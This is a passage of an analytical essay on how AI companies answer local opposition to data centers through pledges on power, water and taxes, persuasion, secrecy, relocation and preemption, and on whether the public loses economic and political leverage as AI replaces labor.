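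The researchers also could not measure how much social pressure each mill faced, and they relied heavily on managers' explanations of their own good behavior. A mill may stay well below its limit simply to avoid exceeding it when equipment fails. The result also does not carry over to every industry. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that social pressure was generally weak and regulation was still essential. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), by the same three researchers who studied the mills, found limits to social pressure in trucking.

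A hyperscale data center is like a paper mill on the waterfront because it is highly visible and its well-known owner will want more permits. An employer that automates its back office is more like a small manufacturer or a trucking firm, which few outsiders watch. The mills also spent their money to keep making paper rather than to cut production.

AI companies have responded to opposition mainly by making concessions, trying to persuade people, concealing their plans, relocating, and getting a higher authority to override the objectors.

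### Concessions on power, water and taxes

Microsoft made the first big set of promises on January 13, 2026, in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*. The company said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers. It called asking the public to pay more for electricity because of AI "unfair and politically unrealistic." Microsoft also promised to put back more water than it withdraws, publish water use for each region, and train local workers. Its president, Brad Smith, told GeekWire the change was both right and smart.

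One of Microsoft's water targets would still allow its total water use to rise. The company plans to reduce its "water-use intensity", the water it uses relative to its computing, by 40% by 2030. If its computing tripled over the same period, its total water use would rise by 80%. Its separate promise to replenish water is meant to make up for this, but some of the replenishment comes from restoring wetlands, which may not help a town whose wells run low in summer.

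OpenAI followed a week later with a promise for Stargate, its data center program. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) says the company will cover its own energy costs so that its operations don't raise local electricity prices, and will have a separate plan for each site. In Wisconsin, for example, its partners agreed to pay for all the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of both companies' plans were still unclear.

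Anthropic's promise, made in February, is the most specific about prices. *Covering electricity price increases* commits the company to paying for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. Where it has not yet brought new power plants online, it will also estimate how much its demand raises prices and cover that amount. Covering price increases matters because most of the rise in household costs that Zhou and colleagues projected for Texas came from higher wholesale prices, and a developer that paid only for grid upgrades would leave households to pay for that increase. The estimate depends on what prices would have been without the data center, and the pledge does not specify how to calculate this or who would settle a disagreement.

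These promises are also weaker for rented computers, even though a higher bill affects residents the same way whoever owns the data center. Microsoft's promise covers data centers that it builds, owns and operates. Anthropic says only that it is "exploring further ways" to deal with the effects of capacity it leases from existing data centers.

On March 4, President Trump announced a joint pledge by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The companies agreed to build, bring or buy the power they need, and to pay for new infrastructure whether or not they use the electricity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Boak and Daly (2026) report in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed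 by July.

Companies have also begun giving up tax breaks, though partly because officials were about to stop offering them. KWBU's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in local taxes* (2026) covers a Texas Tribune investigation of 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers. In return for the $1 billion in tax breaks, the developers guaranteed 465 jobs, or one job for every $2 million or more in lost taxes. Some of these data centers would not have come without the tax breaks, so the true cost per job may be lower. Gerber's *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (2026) reports that Indiana's governor and some city officials have turned against such deals.

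Developers elsewhere still ask for tax breaks. In Michigan's Saline Township, where OpenAI has a Stargate campus, the developer of a data center called The Barn requested a $147 million tax break in 2026. The township approved one about one-ninth that size (Gardner, 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*). OpenAI's pledge doesn't include refusing tax breaks, so a Stargate partner could request one without violating the pledge.

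### Which promises are enforceable, and which have been kept

A company's public promise is hard to enforce unless somebody writes it into a contract, a permit or an electricity tariff (a utility's official list of prices and terms). The *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (Trump, 2026) describes the companies as guaranteeing that household costs will not rise, but it includes no penalty and no way to check whether they comply. *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that energy market experts did not expect the pledge to protect households.

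Congress came close to making part of the pledge law. On September 16, 2026, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill requiring utilities to recover the full cost of grid upgrades from the large data centers that need them. Two weeks later, 57 senators voted to take it up, three short of the 60 needed. *Amazon's data centre commitment* (Inside the Suits, 2026) lists both votes. The bill's failure may matter less than it appears to. Analysts cited in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) thought the bill would largely have reinforced what states were already doing through tariffs for very large customers.

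Indiana has one of these tariffs. Under a February 2025 order from the state's regulator, a customer of Indiana Michigan Power that needs 70 megawatts or more at one site must sign up for at least 12 years. The customer pays each month for at least 80% of its contracted capacity, so a data center that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 100 still pays the demand charge on 400. The customer also owes a fee if it cuts its contracted capacity by more than a fifth. These terms protect other customers from paying for power lines to a data center that closes early or never fills up.

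Amazon says it guarantees payment for 80% of its projected demand in that utility's territory. Inside the Suits points out that the tariff already requires this of any data center that size. Amazon doesn't claim otherwise, but a resident could easily think the guarantee is voluntary.

| Promise | Main terms | What could enforce it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 2026 | Pay full power costs, replenish water, seek no local property tax cuts | Reputation, and tariffs where states adopt them | Giving up tax breaks in Georgia and an incentive in Wisconsin |
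| OpenAI, January 2026 | Pay its own way on energy at every Stargate site | Reputation, and tariffs where states adopt them | Special electricity rate proposed in Wisconsin |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pay for grid upgrades and cover price increases | Reputation | Depends on estimates of what prices would have been |
| White House pledge, March 2026 | Supply or buy new power and pay for infrastructure | Nothing in its text | More signatories, and a failed bill |
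| Amazon, October 2026 | Publish energy and water use, end secrecy agreements, spend $1 billion | Reputation | First annual figures due by October 2027 |
| Indiana tariff, 2025 | Pay for at least 80% of contracted capacity | State regulator | In force |

Microsoft's promise on taxes has the best record. In a handout for host communities, Microsoft (2026) says it won't ask municipalities to reduce their property tax rates for its data centers. It has gone further in Georgia, where it is canceling tax breaks it already had. Hansen (2026), in *Microsoft works to unwind tax breaks for its metro Atlanta data centers*, values two of them at $14.6 million and $17.1 million over ten years, though some of those years have passed. In September, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, announced that Microsoft would give up an incentive of up to $5 million a year so that the village could cut property taxes, according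 to Urban Milwaukee's *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*.

The concession had real value for the towns but cost Microsoft little, because the company keeps a much larger benefit from the state. Georgia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, which costs the state billions of dollars a year across the industry. A county commissioner told colleagues that Microsoft had found the state's incentives good enough without the county's.

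The promises on electricity are much harder to check, because a household's bill can go up with storms, gas prices or old power lines even if a nearby data center pays everything it owes. The best evidence will come from utilities' filings, which show who pays for each new line. The promises also apply to future costs. Customers in seven states are already paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, and none of the companies has offered to refund them.

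### Persuasion

Companies have also tried to win people over without changing the project. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have held town halls, sponsored community groups and dropped requests for tax breaks, with mixed results, as Stan (2026) describes in *Big Tech’s charm offensive to get data centres built*. *The New York Times* reported that Meta spent $6.4 million in the last two months of 2025 on television advertisements about how its data centers had helped small towns.

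Amazon combined a concession with an argument about China. On October 2, 2026, it promised more than $1 billion over five years for community college, job training and home energy improvements in counties with its data centers (Capelouto, 2026, *Amazon launches new data center commitments*). At the same time, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, warned that local opposition threatened America's lead in AI (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon pledges $1B to data center communities*).

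Amazon's planned $1 billion investment in data center communities may not be an increase. The company had already spent more than $1 billion in them over the previous three years, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash against rollouts* (2026). If both totals cover the same kinds of spending, the annual rate would fall from about $330 million to about $200 million.

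Politicians have made the industry's case too. Trump told governors and executives in July that they had to convince their communities, and that towns with data centers would be rich. *Data Centers and Electricity Prices* (McDonald, 2026) contrasts Energy Secretary Chris Wright's view that data centers are a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity" with midterm advertisements that claimed the opposite.

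The larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state rules on AI. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favor regulating AI.

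Political spending is probably better at preventing a national limit than at winning a local vote. Opponents of a national moratorium need only one chamber of Congress or the president on their side, while a town's residents may vote directly on a data center. Residents who already distrust AI companies may take expensive advertising as another reason to vote no.

### Concealment

Developers may prefer to keep a project secret until it is nearly settled. Many have asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal who is behind a project or what it will need. One ordinary reason is that a landowner who learns the buyer is Amazon will ask for a higher price. Secrecy also gives opponents less time to organize before the company gets its permits.

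Amazon has stopped using nondisclosure agreements with government agencies, according to WSOC TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). By saying it "no longer" uses them, the company conceded that it once did. This is one of the easier promises to test, because any such agreement between Amazon and a county dated after October 2 would break it. The promise might not cover a separate developer that builds a data center and then rents it to Amazon.

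Amazon has considered how to talk about automation. In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported on internal documents about the company's warehouse robots. Its robotics team wanted to automate 75% of operations, and executives had told the board that robots could let Amazon avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033 while selling about twice as many products. The documents included suggestions to say "advanced technology" instead of "automation" or "AI", and to call a robot a "cobot", which implies that it works alongside a person. Amazon also considered taking part in more local parades and toy drives so that people would see it as a good corporate citizen.

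Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view. It denied telling executives to avoid particular words, and said its community work had nothing to do with automation. The drafts show what some employees thought worth considering, and the company may have rejected their advice. Still, workers would struggle to fight the plan whatever it was called, because most of the 600,000 people affected would never have been hired by Amazon and wouldn't know they had missed out on a job.

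### Relocation and override

Developers can relocate easily when a neighboring community is more welcoming. Microsoft dropped a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. About three months later, neighboring Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data center buildings. Microsoft may have wanted to build in both places, so this doesn't prove that the Caledonia project moved.

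Sometimes a developer keeps the site but changes the terms of the project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for a data center called Project Blue, which would have used the city's water. The developer went ahead with plans for the same land under county rules, with a cooling system that needed much less water. The refusal didn't stop the project but may have reduced its water use. Google made larger changes in Minnesota, where protests twice delayed a council's vote. It won approval after shrinking the project and dropping a request for an $80 million tax break, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*.

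When neither works, a company can ask a higher level of government to take the decision away from the people refusing, which is called preemption. AI companies have had limited success with this so far. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for a national law to replace them. Although Trump wants to build faster, he was unwilling to propose directly overriding local control of land. Under the order, the national law would leave alone the states' rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

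Developers can get around local councils by building on federal land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Local zoning has much less force on federal property. Neighbors may also mind less, because some of these sites have hosted nuclear work for decades. But the sites still need power, and the transmission lines may have to cross land where people can object.

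Overriding a local refusal can also fail. In 2025 a British minister approved a data center in Iver, west of London, that the local council had refused. Campaigners sued, and in January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a serious error in handling the environmental effects and that the approval should not stand. An override gives a company a legal license but does not improve its social license, so the objectors remain and may now have a better case in court.

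### How much a concession is worth

A simple formula shows when a concession saves a company money. Suppose it costs *K*. Without it, the chance of a delay is *q*₀, and with it the chance falls to *q*₁. The delay would last *w* weeks and cost *c* a week. The concession pays for itself if

*K* < (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *w* × *c*.

For example, suppose a concession cuts the chance of a 26-week delay from 50% to 20%, and each week of delay costs $20 million, as estimated for a very large mine. The concession is then worth at most 0.3 × 26 × $20 million, or $156 million, to the developer. The two probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real project.

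A delay to a large data center probably costs more. SemiAnalysis estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of AI computing generates $10 billion to $12 billion a year in rental revenue, or roughly $200 million a week. With the same illustrative probabilities, the limit rises to $1.56 billion.

That is too high, because lost revenue overstates the developer's loss. A developer doesn't pay for electricity while the building is unfinished, and it may be able to put the chips in another data center. It also gets much of the revenue later. If the true loss is a quarter of the revenue, or $50 million a week, the limit is $390 million. On the other hand, chips that sit unused for six months lose value as they become obsolete, while ore in the ground keeps its value.

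Tax concessions look very cheap compared with delay. At $50 million a week, a 26-week delay costs $1.3 billion, so giving up a $17.1 million tax break is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that delay by about 1.3 percentage points. Companies could probably afford to offer towns much more than they have, but they may hold back because a generous deal in one town becomes the minimum that the next town asks for.

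A national pledge also has to cover places where nobody would have objected. If the average project has a one in eight chance of a 26-week delay, and the pledge reduces this to one in sixteen, then at $50 million per week of delay the pledge is worth about $81 million per gigawatt-sized site. That is far less than the $390 million for a site where opposition was likely.

The formula fails when no payment would persuade residents to accept the project. Paying them then doesn't lower the chance of delay, so *q*₁ equals *q*₀ and the limit is zero, however much the delay costs. An offer can make things worse if people see it as a bribe.

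Suppose 1,000 people in a town do not support a data center, and they name the same prices as respondents to the National Security Institute's survey. Offering each the median of $10,000 would cost at most $10 million and might satisfy about half. Winning over the 220 who want more than $1 million would cost more than $220 million, and some of them would presumably refuse any sum. These 220 are also the most likely to sue or pack a council meeting, so a concession that pleases the average resident may hardly change the chance of a delay.

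This makes relocation and override more attractive to developers, since neither requires residents to agree. It also favors concessions that change the project itself. A homeowner who won't accept money to put up with noise might drop the objection if the noise stopped.

### Whether opposition has slowed automation itself

The companies' pledges cover power, water, taxes and training (mostly for data center jobs or for using AI), but none limits what their AI can be used for. Opposition has changed where and how companies build, and it may have delayed new computing capacity by weeks or a few months. The best place to look for evidence that it has slowed automation more directly is among employers who automated work and then changed course.

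Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost, which lowered quality, and that it would recruit people so customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant, although many commentators treated the announcement as a defeat for automation. By late 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

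Siemiatkowski gave a business reason, service quality, for going back to human agents in 2025. Customer complaints are a kind of public pressure, but these were about poor service, and a better chatbot would resolve them. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so a company with the same concern might not go back to human agents today.

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, faced something closer to a public refusal. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that the company would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Users were furious, and some said they were deleting the app. Within weeks von Ahn wrote that he did not see AI replacing what employees do, though it is less clear that he changed the plan itself.

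| Employer | What it reversed | Main reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, 2024 | A test of AI order-taking at drive-throughs | Business, after order mistakes | Interest in voice ordering |
| Klarna, 2025 | Relying almost wholly on AI for customer service | Business, after poor quality | The AI assistant |
| Duolingo, 2025 | Its public message about AI and jobs | Public anger | Use of AI to make courses |
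| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | 45 job cuts | Union challenge and a factual error | The voice bot |
| National Eating Disorders Association, 2023 | A chatbot for people seeking help | Safety, after harmful dieting advice | The closure of its human helpline |

Safety concerns can also slow a company down without public opposition. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in late 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited better security and alignment as the reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Attributing every pause or reversal to public opinion would greatly exaggerate the public's power.

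Motives are often mixed, and executives may disguise them by citing quality when they gave in to angry customers, or by saying they listened to people when their software didn't work. Timing helps a little in identifying the motive. Duolingo changed its message within weeks of the anger and before any new evidence about how well its AI worked, so public anger is the best explanation. Klarna changed its message more than a year after its announcement, once it had seen the results.

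A count of reversals would also leave out employers that never automated a job because they feared the reaction, since companies rarely announce chatbots they decided not to launch. One way to look for this effect would be to compare how quickly companies automate similar tasks that the public can and can't see, such as writing advertisements and writing internal reports. If fear of the public is slowing automation, well-known brands should automate the visible work more slowly than the internal work, and companies unknown to consumers should automate both at the same pace.

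## What happens to public leverage as AI replaces labor

Residents, workers and officials have won concessions on AI because they can still cost companies money, but they may not keep that power. A port strike works because ships need people to unload them, and it would achieve little at a port where machines did all the unloading. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people in general will lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work that made them needed. If that is right, the opposition of 2026 has more power than a later movement of the same size would.

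### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and boycotting, but more because these systems can't run without human work and thought. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

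In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labor. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, wages would no longer support that demand. People might still live well on investments or state benefits while directing a shrinking share of what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford even necessities.

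Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to today's rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for administration and policing would depend on its citizens even less.

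The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out too. AI can now write, recommend and converse, so harmful ideas could spread without that limit, and faster than people learn to resist them. This matters for social license because acceptance is an opinion, and if people form their opinions of AI largely by talking to AI, companies could gain acceptance without treating anyone better.

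Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. If a state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, the payments make up for lost wages, but citizens then rely on the state for money and the state no longer needs their taxes. This can happen without anyone intending it, as employers, officials and consumers each choose AI because it is cheaper or better.

Applied to social license, the argument has four premises:

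1. Companies and governments heed people partly because they need their labor, taxes, spending and compliance.
2. AI will greatly reduce that need.
3. Ignoring people will then cost companies and governments less.
4. Votes, land, courts and protest won't make up for the loss, because they rest on institutions that AI is changing too.

### Do governments heed only the people they need?

People can have political leverage without doing much paid work. Governments in rich democracies, for example, are very reluctant to cut pensions, because retired people vote. Norway also remained a democracy as it became rich from oil.

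But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still taxes wages and needs nurses and soldiers. Pensioners live among workers who are related to them and expect to retire one day. Neither case involves a state that could do without its whole population, and no such state has existed. The premise is only that governments listen to people partly because they need them, which seems right. Norway's history suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxing workers if the institutions are there first, which is encouraging for countries that are already democracies.

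### How far AI reduces the need for people

Some economists expect people to stay useful even if AI is better at everything. Computing power is limited, so a company may prefer to use all of it to design drugs and pay a person to keep the accounts, even if AI would keep them better. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, attributes this argument to the economics writer Noah Smith, who allows for an exception: if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI. Mohseni replies that the argument shows people would add something to production, but not that their contribution would be worth as much as what they need to live on.

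The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that AI will replace labor quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing an AI method from spreading it through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades, as it did with electricity, because companies have to reorganize their work and institutions hold back risky uses. They also expect many people to move into jobs supervising AI during that time.

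The evidence from 2026 is mixed. People took up chatbots far faster than factories adopted electric motors, but using a chatbot does not necessarily mean automating a job. Layoffs are more relevant. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The paper also cites more than 100,000 layoffs in the technology industry in 2025, with AI named as a main reason in over half the cases. These explanations come partly from the companies themselves, and blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to hiring too many people.

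Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption looks right so far for uses that need a permit, such as driverless cars, which still run in a limited number of cities. It looks too cautious for software, which a company can adopt without asking anyone. Even if they are right about the whole economy, the public would still lose leverage, only slowly. The institutions they count on to slow AI also depend on people, such as inspectors, managers and members of professional bodies, who may no longer slow it much if they hand their own work to AI.

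Leverage could also rise before it falls. If AI does 90% of a job and a person must do the rest, a strike by that one person can stop the whole job. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar pattern in wages with a simplified model, inspired by earlier simulations, in which wages grow early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers winning large raises today could therefore be in that early stage.

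People may lose influence over their work before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If a team wins because its human member lets the AI make the judgments, human values have less effect on what the company produces, but this wouldn't show up in employment figures because the company still employs somebody.

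### What it costs to ignore people

People who are no longer needed can still cause trouble, and a company or government may treat them well to avoid it. Mohseni's game-theory model includes both the leverage of being needed and the leverage of being able to cause trouble. In the model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI remains a tool, the AI side represents the people who control it, which is the more useful reading for social license.

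Suppose the controlling party cares nothing for everyone else. In the model, it will accept a division that leaves them better off than before AI only if

*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

Here *x* is the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before. *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the controlling party could produce without them, so 1 − *θ* is the fraction that depends on them. *γ* is the fraction of full output that the party would lose to the trouble people could cause if bargaining failed.

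In Mohseni's version, *x* is one quarter if AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. If the controlling party could produce 70% of its output alone and people could make it lose another 10%, their leverage is 40%, which is more than *x*. If it could produce 95% alone and people could make it lose only another 2%, their leverage is 7%, which is less than *x*, so no division it would accept leaves them as well off as before.

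Growth could still protect people. If AI made resources twenty times as productive, people would need only a 5% share to live as well as before, and leverage of 7% would be enough again. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people easier to satisfy, but points out that a party that didn't care about them and had nothing to fear would begrudge even a tiny share. Living as well as before is also a low standard, since a household could be comfortable on its 5% and have no say in what happens to the other 95%.

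Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will become more independent and that the harm people can do will shrink relative to what AI produces. The second assumption is easy to doubt, because rich and complicated systems can be fragile. A few people who can cut the power to a very large data center can threaten more damage than machine breakers could two centuries ago. But it would be dangerous for a society to rely on sabotage as a source of public influence, and governments would have good reasons to prevent it.

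### Whether votes, land and courts would still work

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond to the disempowerment argument by suggesting that people may not need economic leverage if they keep political power. They propose a new kind of company that humans own and AI runs, and they expect such companies to accumulate a lot of wealth. But voters could tax and redistribute that wealth, forbid AI in critical sectors, or let only companies with a good record grow large.

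All of this is possible today, as voters' success against data centers in November 2026 showed. But Arbel and colleagues assume that people will keep these powers, which is the point in dispute. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while officials rely on AI to tell them what the law is and how to change it, and while AI companies use their growing wealth to influence policy. Mohseni adds that somebody has to enforce the law, and if the enforcers no longer need the public, the law protects people only if the enforcers care about them.

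Land should stay valuable to developers for longer than labor does, because even fully automated companies need somewhere to put their computers. But a developer may not need land in any particular town. Mohseni proves that if a buyer can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the buyer needs the input. A town with a good site therefore has little leverage if 50 others have one like it. The local restrictions spreading across American counties may be giving towns joint leverage, but only if enough of the best sites are closed to developers at the same time.

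The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that worsens disempowerment and omit the feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The European Union also protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly, so disempowerment seems unlikely to follow the same course worldwide.

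Jedlička also proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they *expect* AI to transform everything. On this view, a forecast of disempowerment can help prevent it by alarming people early enough.

Jedlička is right that public resistance gets too little attention in *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Gradual Disempowerment* says people would "not necessarily" notice and stop the process, because companies that gain from AI would use their wealth to sway both government and public opinion. This explains why resistance might fail, but not how often it would. Differences between countries make it more likely that some country holds back, but Kulveit and colleagues expect a country that gives up the gains from AI to lose power to those that don't. The textile workers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect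 and that disempowerment remains a possible outcome.

### A mine that cannot leave

Automation does not always weaken the people it affects. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described a pattern in mining and other foreign investments that became known as the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarizes how it works. The company has the upper hand at first because the country wants its investment. Once the company has built the mine, it can't take the mine away, so the government can demand better terms.

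A mine's construction can weaken its opponents and strengthen the government because the two want different things. Residents who want no mine have lost once it exists, which fits the finding that opponents lose most of their power when construction starts. A government that wants a larger share of the profits is in a strong position only once the mine exists, because the company will usually keep operating as long as it earns more by staying than by leaving.

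Companies have found ways to protect themselves. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* points out that international investment agreements now shield investors from renegotiation, so a government has to get its first contract right. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, add that a company exposed to such demands has a reason to influence the host country's politics by any means it can. They also suggest that countries sign treaties limiting their own power because a few poor countries that sign can push all the others into signing, which leaves every one of them worse off.

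Workers face the reverse of Vernon's pattern, in which investing in a mine ties a company to the place. When a company invests in robots, it no longer depends on the people they replace. After dismissing its staff, it may well come to depend on the company that supplies its AI instead.

| Who is bargaining | Before the company invests | After it has invested |
|---|---|---|
| Government that hosts a mine | Weak, because it wants the investment | Stronger, unless a treaty or contract fixes the terms |
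| Residents who want no mine | Can sometimes stop it | Can rarely stop it |
| Workers whose jobs a machine can do | Can withhold work the company needs | Have little left to withhold |
| Town that hosts a data center | Can refuse it | Can't remove it, but may be able to tax it and set terms for expansion |

A town with a finished data center fits Vernon's pattern better than it fits labor's, because the data center still needs the town's land, power and water. Microsoft gave up local incentives it already had in Georgia and Wisconsin, which Vernon would explain by the host communities having more bargaining power by then. But Microsoft also wants to keep building in places like these, so it may have given up the incentives to help it get future permits.

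A town has less leverage over a data center's owner than a country has over a mining company, for two reasons. First, although the building can't move, chips account for much of the cost of an AI data center, and the owner replaces them every few years and can put the new ones somewhere else. Second, many towns have signed tax agreements that last a decade or more and work much like an investment treaty. If a few counties offer these agreements, their neighbors may feel they have to match them.

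A county that gets most of its revenue from data centers starts to resemble a small rentier state, and its officials may listen to the companies before they listen to residents. The county can reduce this risk by spending the money on one-time projects, such as a new school building, so that it could afford to lose the data centers.

### Why companies won't hold back on their own

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model to show why companies may keep automating until people are too poor to buy anything, even though the companies would suffer too.

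Suppose seven firms in an industry each pay $100 for a piece of work that AI could do for $30, so automating it saves $70. The worker who did the work recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere, leaving them $70 worse off. If workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. That loss is spread evenly across all seven firms, so the firm that automated loses only $5 and its six rivals lose the other $30.

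Some work is harder than other work to hand over to AI. In this example, the extra cost of doing so rises steadily from nothing for the easiest work to $100 for the hardest. A firm will automate as long as its $70 saving exceeds this cost plus its own $5 of lost sales, so it stops at 65% of its work. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%. (The numbers match a case that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas plot, scaled up to a wage of $100.)

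The difference affects the firms' owners as well as the workers. At 35%, each firm earns about $6 more per piece of work, averaged over all its work, than if nobody had automated. At 65%, the gain is less than $2. With other numbers, the firms can end up poorer than they would have been without AI.

The firms can all foresee this outcome and still fail to stop. If the other six firms stayed at 35%, a firm that went to 65% would raise its gain from about $6 to nearly $11. If the other six had already gone to 65%, it would still do better to join them, because their layoffs would reduce its sales either way. Every member of an agreement to hold back would have a reason to cheat, and firms can't easily check how much of their rivals' work AI is doing.

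More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the harm it causes. More productive AI also makes it worse because every firm hopes to take customers from the others. A monopolist would automate only as much as was best for the whole industry, because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

Most of the usual remedies don't change a firm's decision. A basic income gives people more to spend, but a firm that automates another job still saves $70 and loses $5. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining and severance pay help somewhat, because workers who recover more of their income keep spending. A union that bargains with its own employer can't recover the sales that the employer's layoffs cost other firms. In the model, only a tax on automation itself removes the whole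 problem. In this example, the tax would be $30 per automated job, equal to the harm the firm does to its rivals.

There are good reasons not to take these numbers literally. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. Firms in the model also produce just as much after the layoffs but sell it for less, so the remaining buyers gain part of what the firms lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their monetary accounting understates what consumers gain from more productive AI. They also say that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to show up in profits.

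The conclusion that employers are unlikely to slow automation for one another's sake is more reliable than the numbers, because a firm that holds back pays the full cost and gets a small part of the benefit. Slowing automation would take a government with authority over all of them that is willing to tax the industry. By then, that industry may be the government's main source of revenue, so voters who want such a tax have a reason not to wait.

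### Proposals for keeping some leverage

Sharing AI's profits would protect people's incomes but not their influence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a tax on AI services, with rebates for the public, but warns that a government could later stop paying. It therefore also proposes giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it to someone else, so people could withhold their computing power much as workers can withhold labor.

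The idea addresses the right problem, but one key among millions gives its holder very little leverage. If the keys together controlled half of a country's computing and 1% of citizens refused to lease theirs, AI companies would lose half a percent of the total. Mohseni's result about interchangeable suppliers also applies here, so keyholders would need something like a union. Many people would also be tempted to sign away their share for decades in return for cash. Limiting leases to a year or two would let them reconsider regularly, as a union does when its contract expires. The government would still have to enforce the scheme and prevent companies from building large amounts of computing outside it.

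Mohseni recommends making binding commitments while people can still halt AI development. A party gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the weaker party has a reason to act early, even if the terms are good. West Coast dockworkers reasoned this way when they sold their work rules in 1960, but their deal left out future recruits. A society making a similar bargain with AI companies would do better to ask for a lasting share that includes people not yet born.

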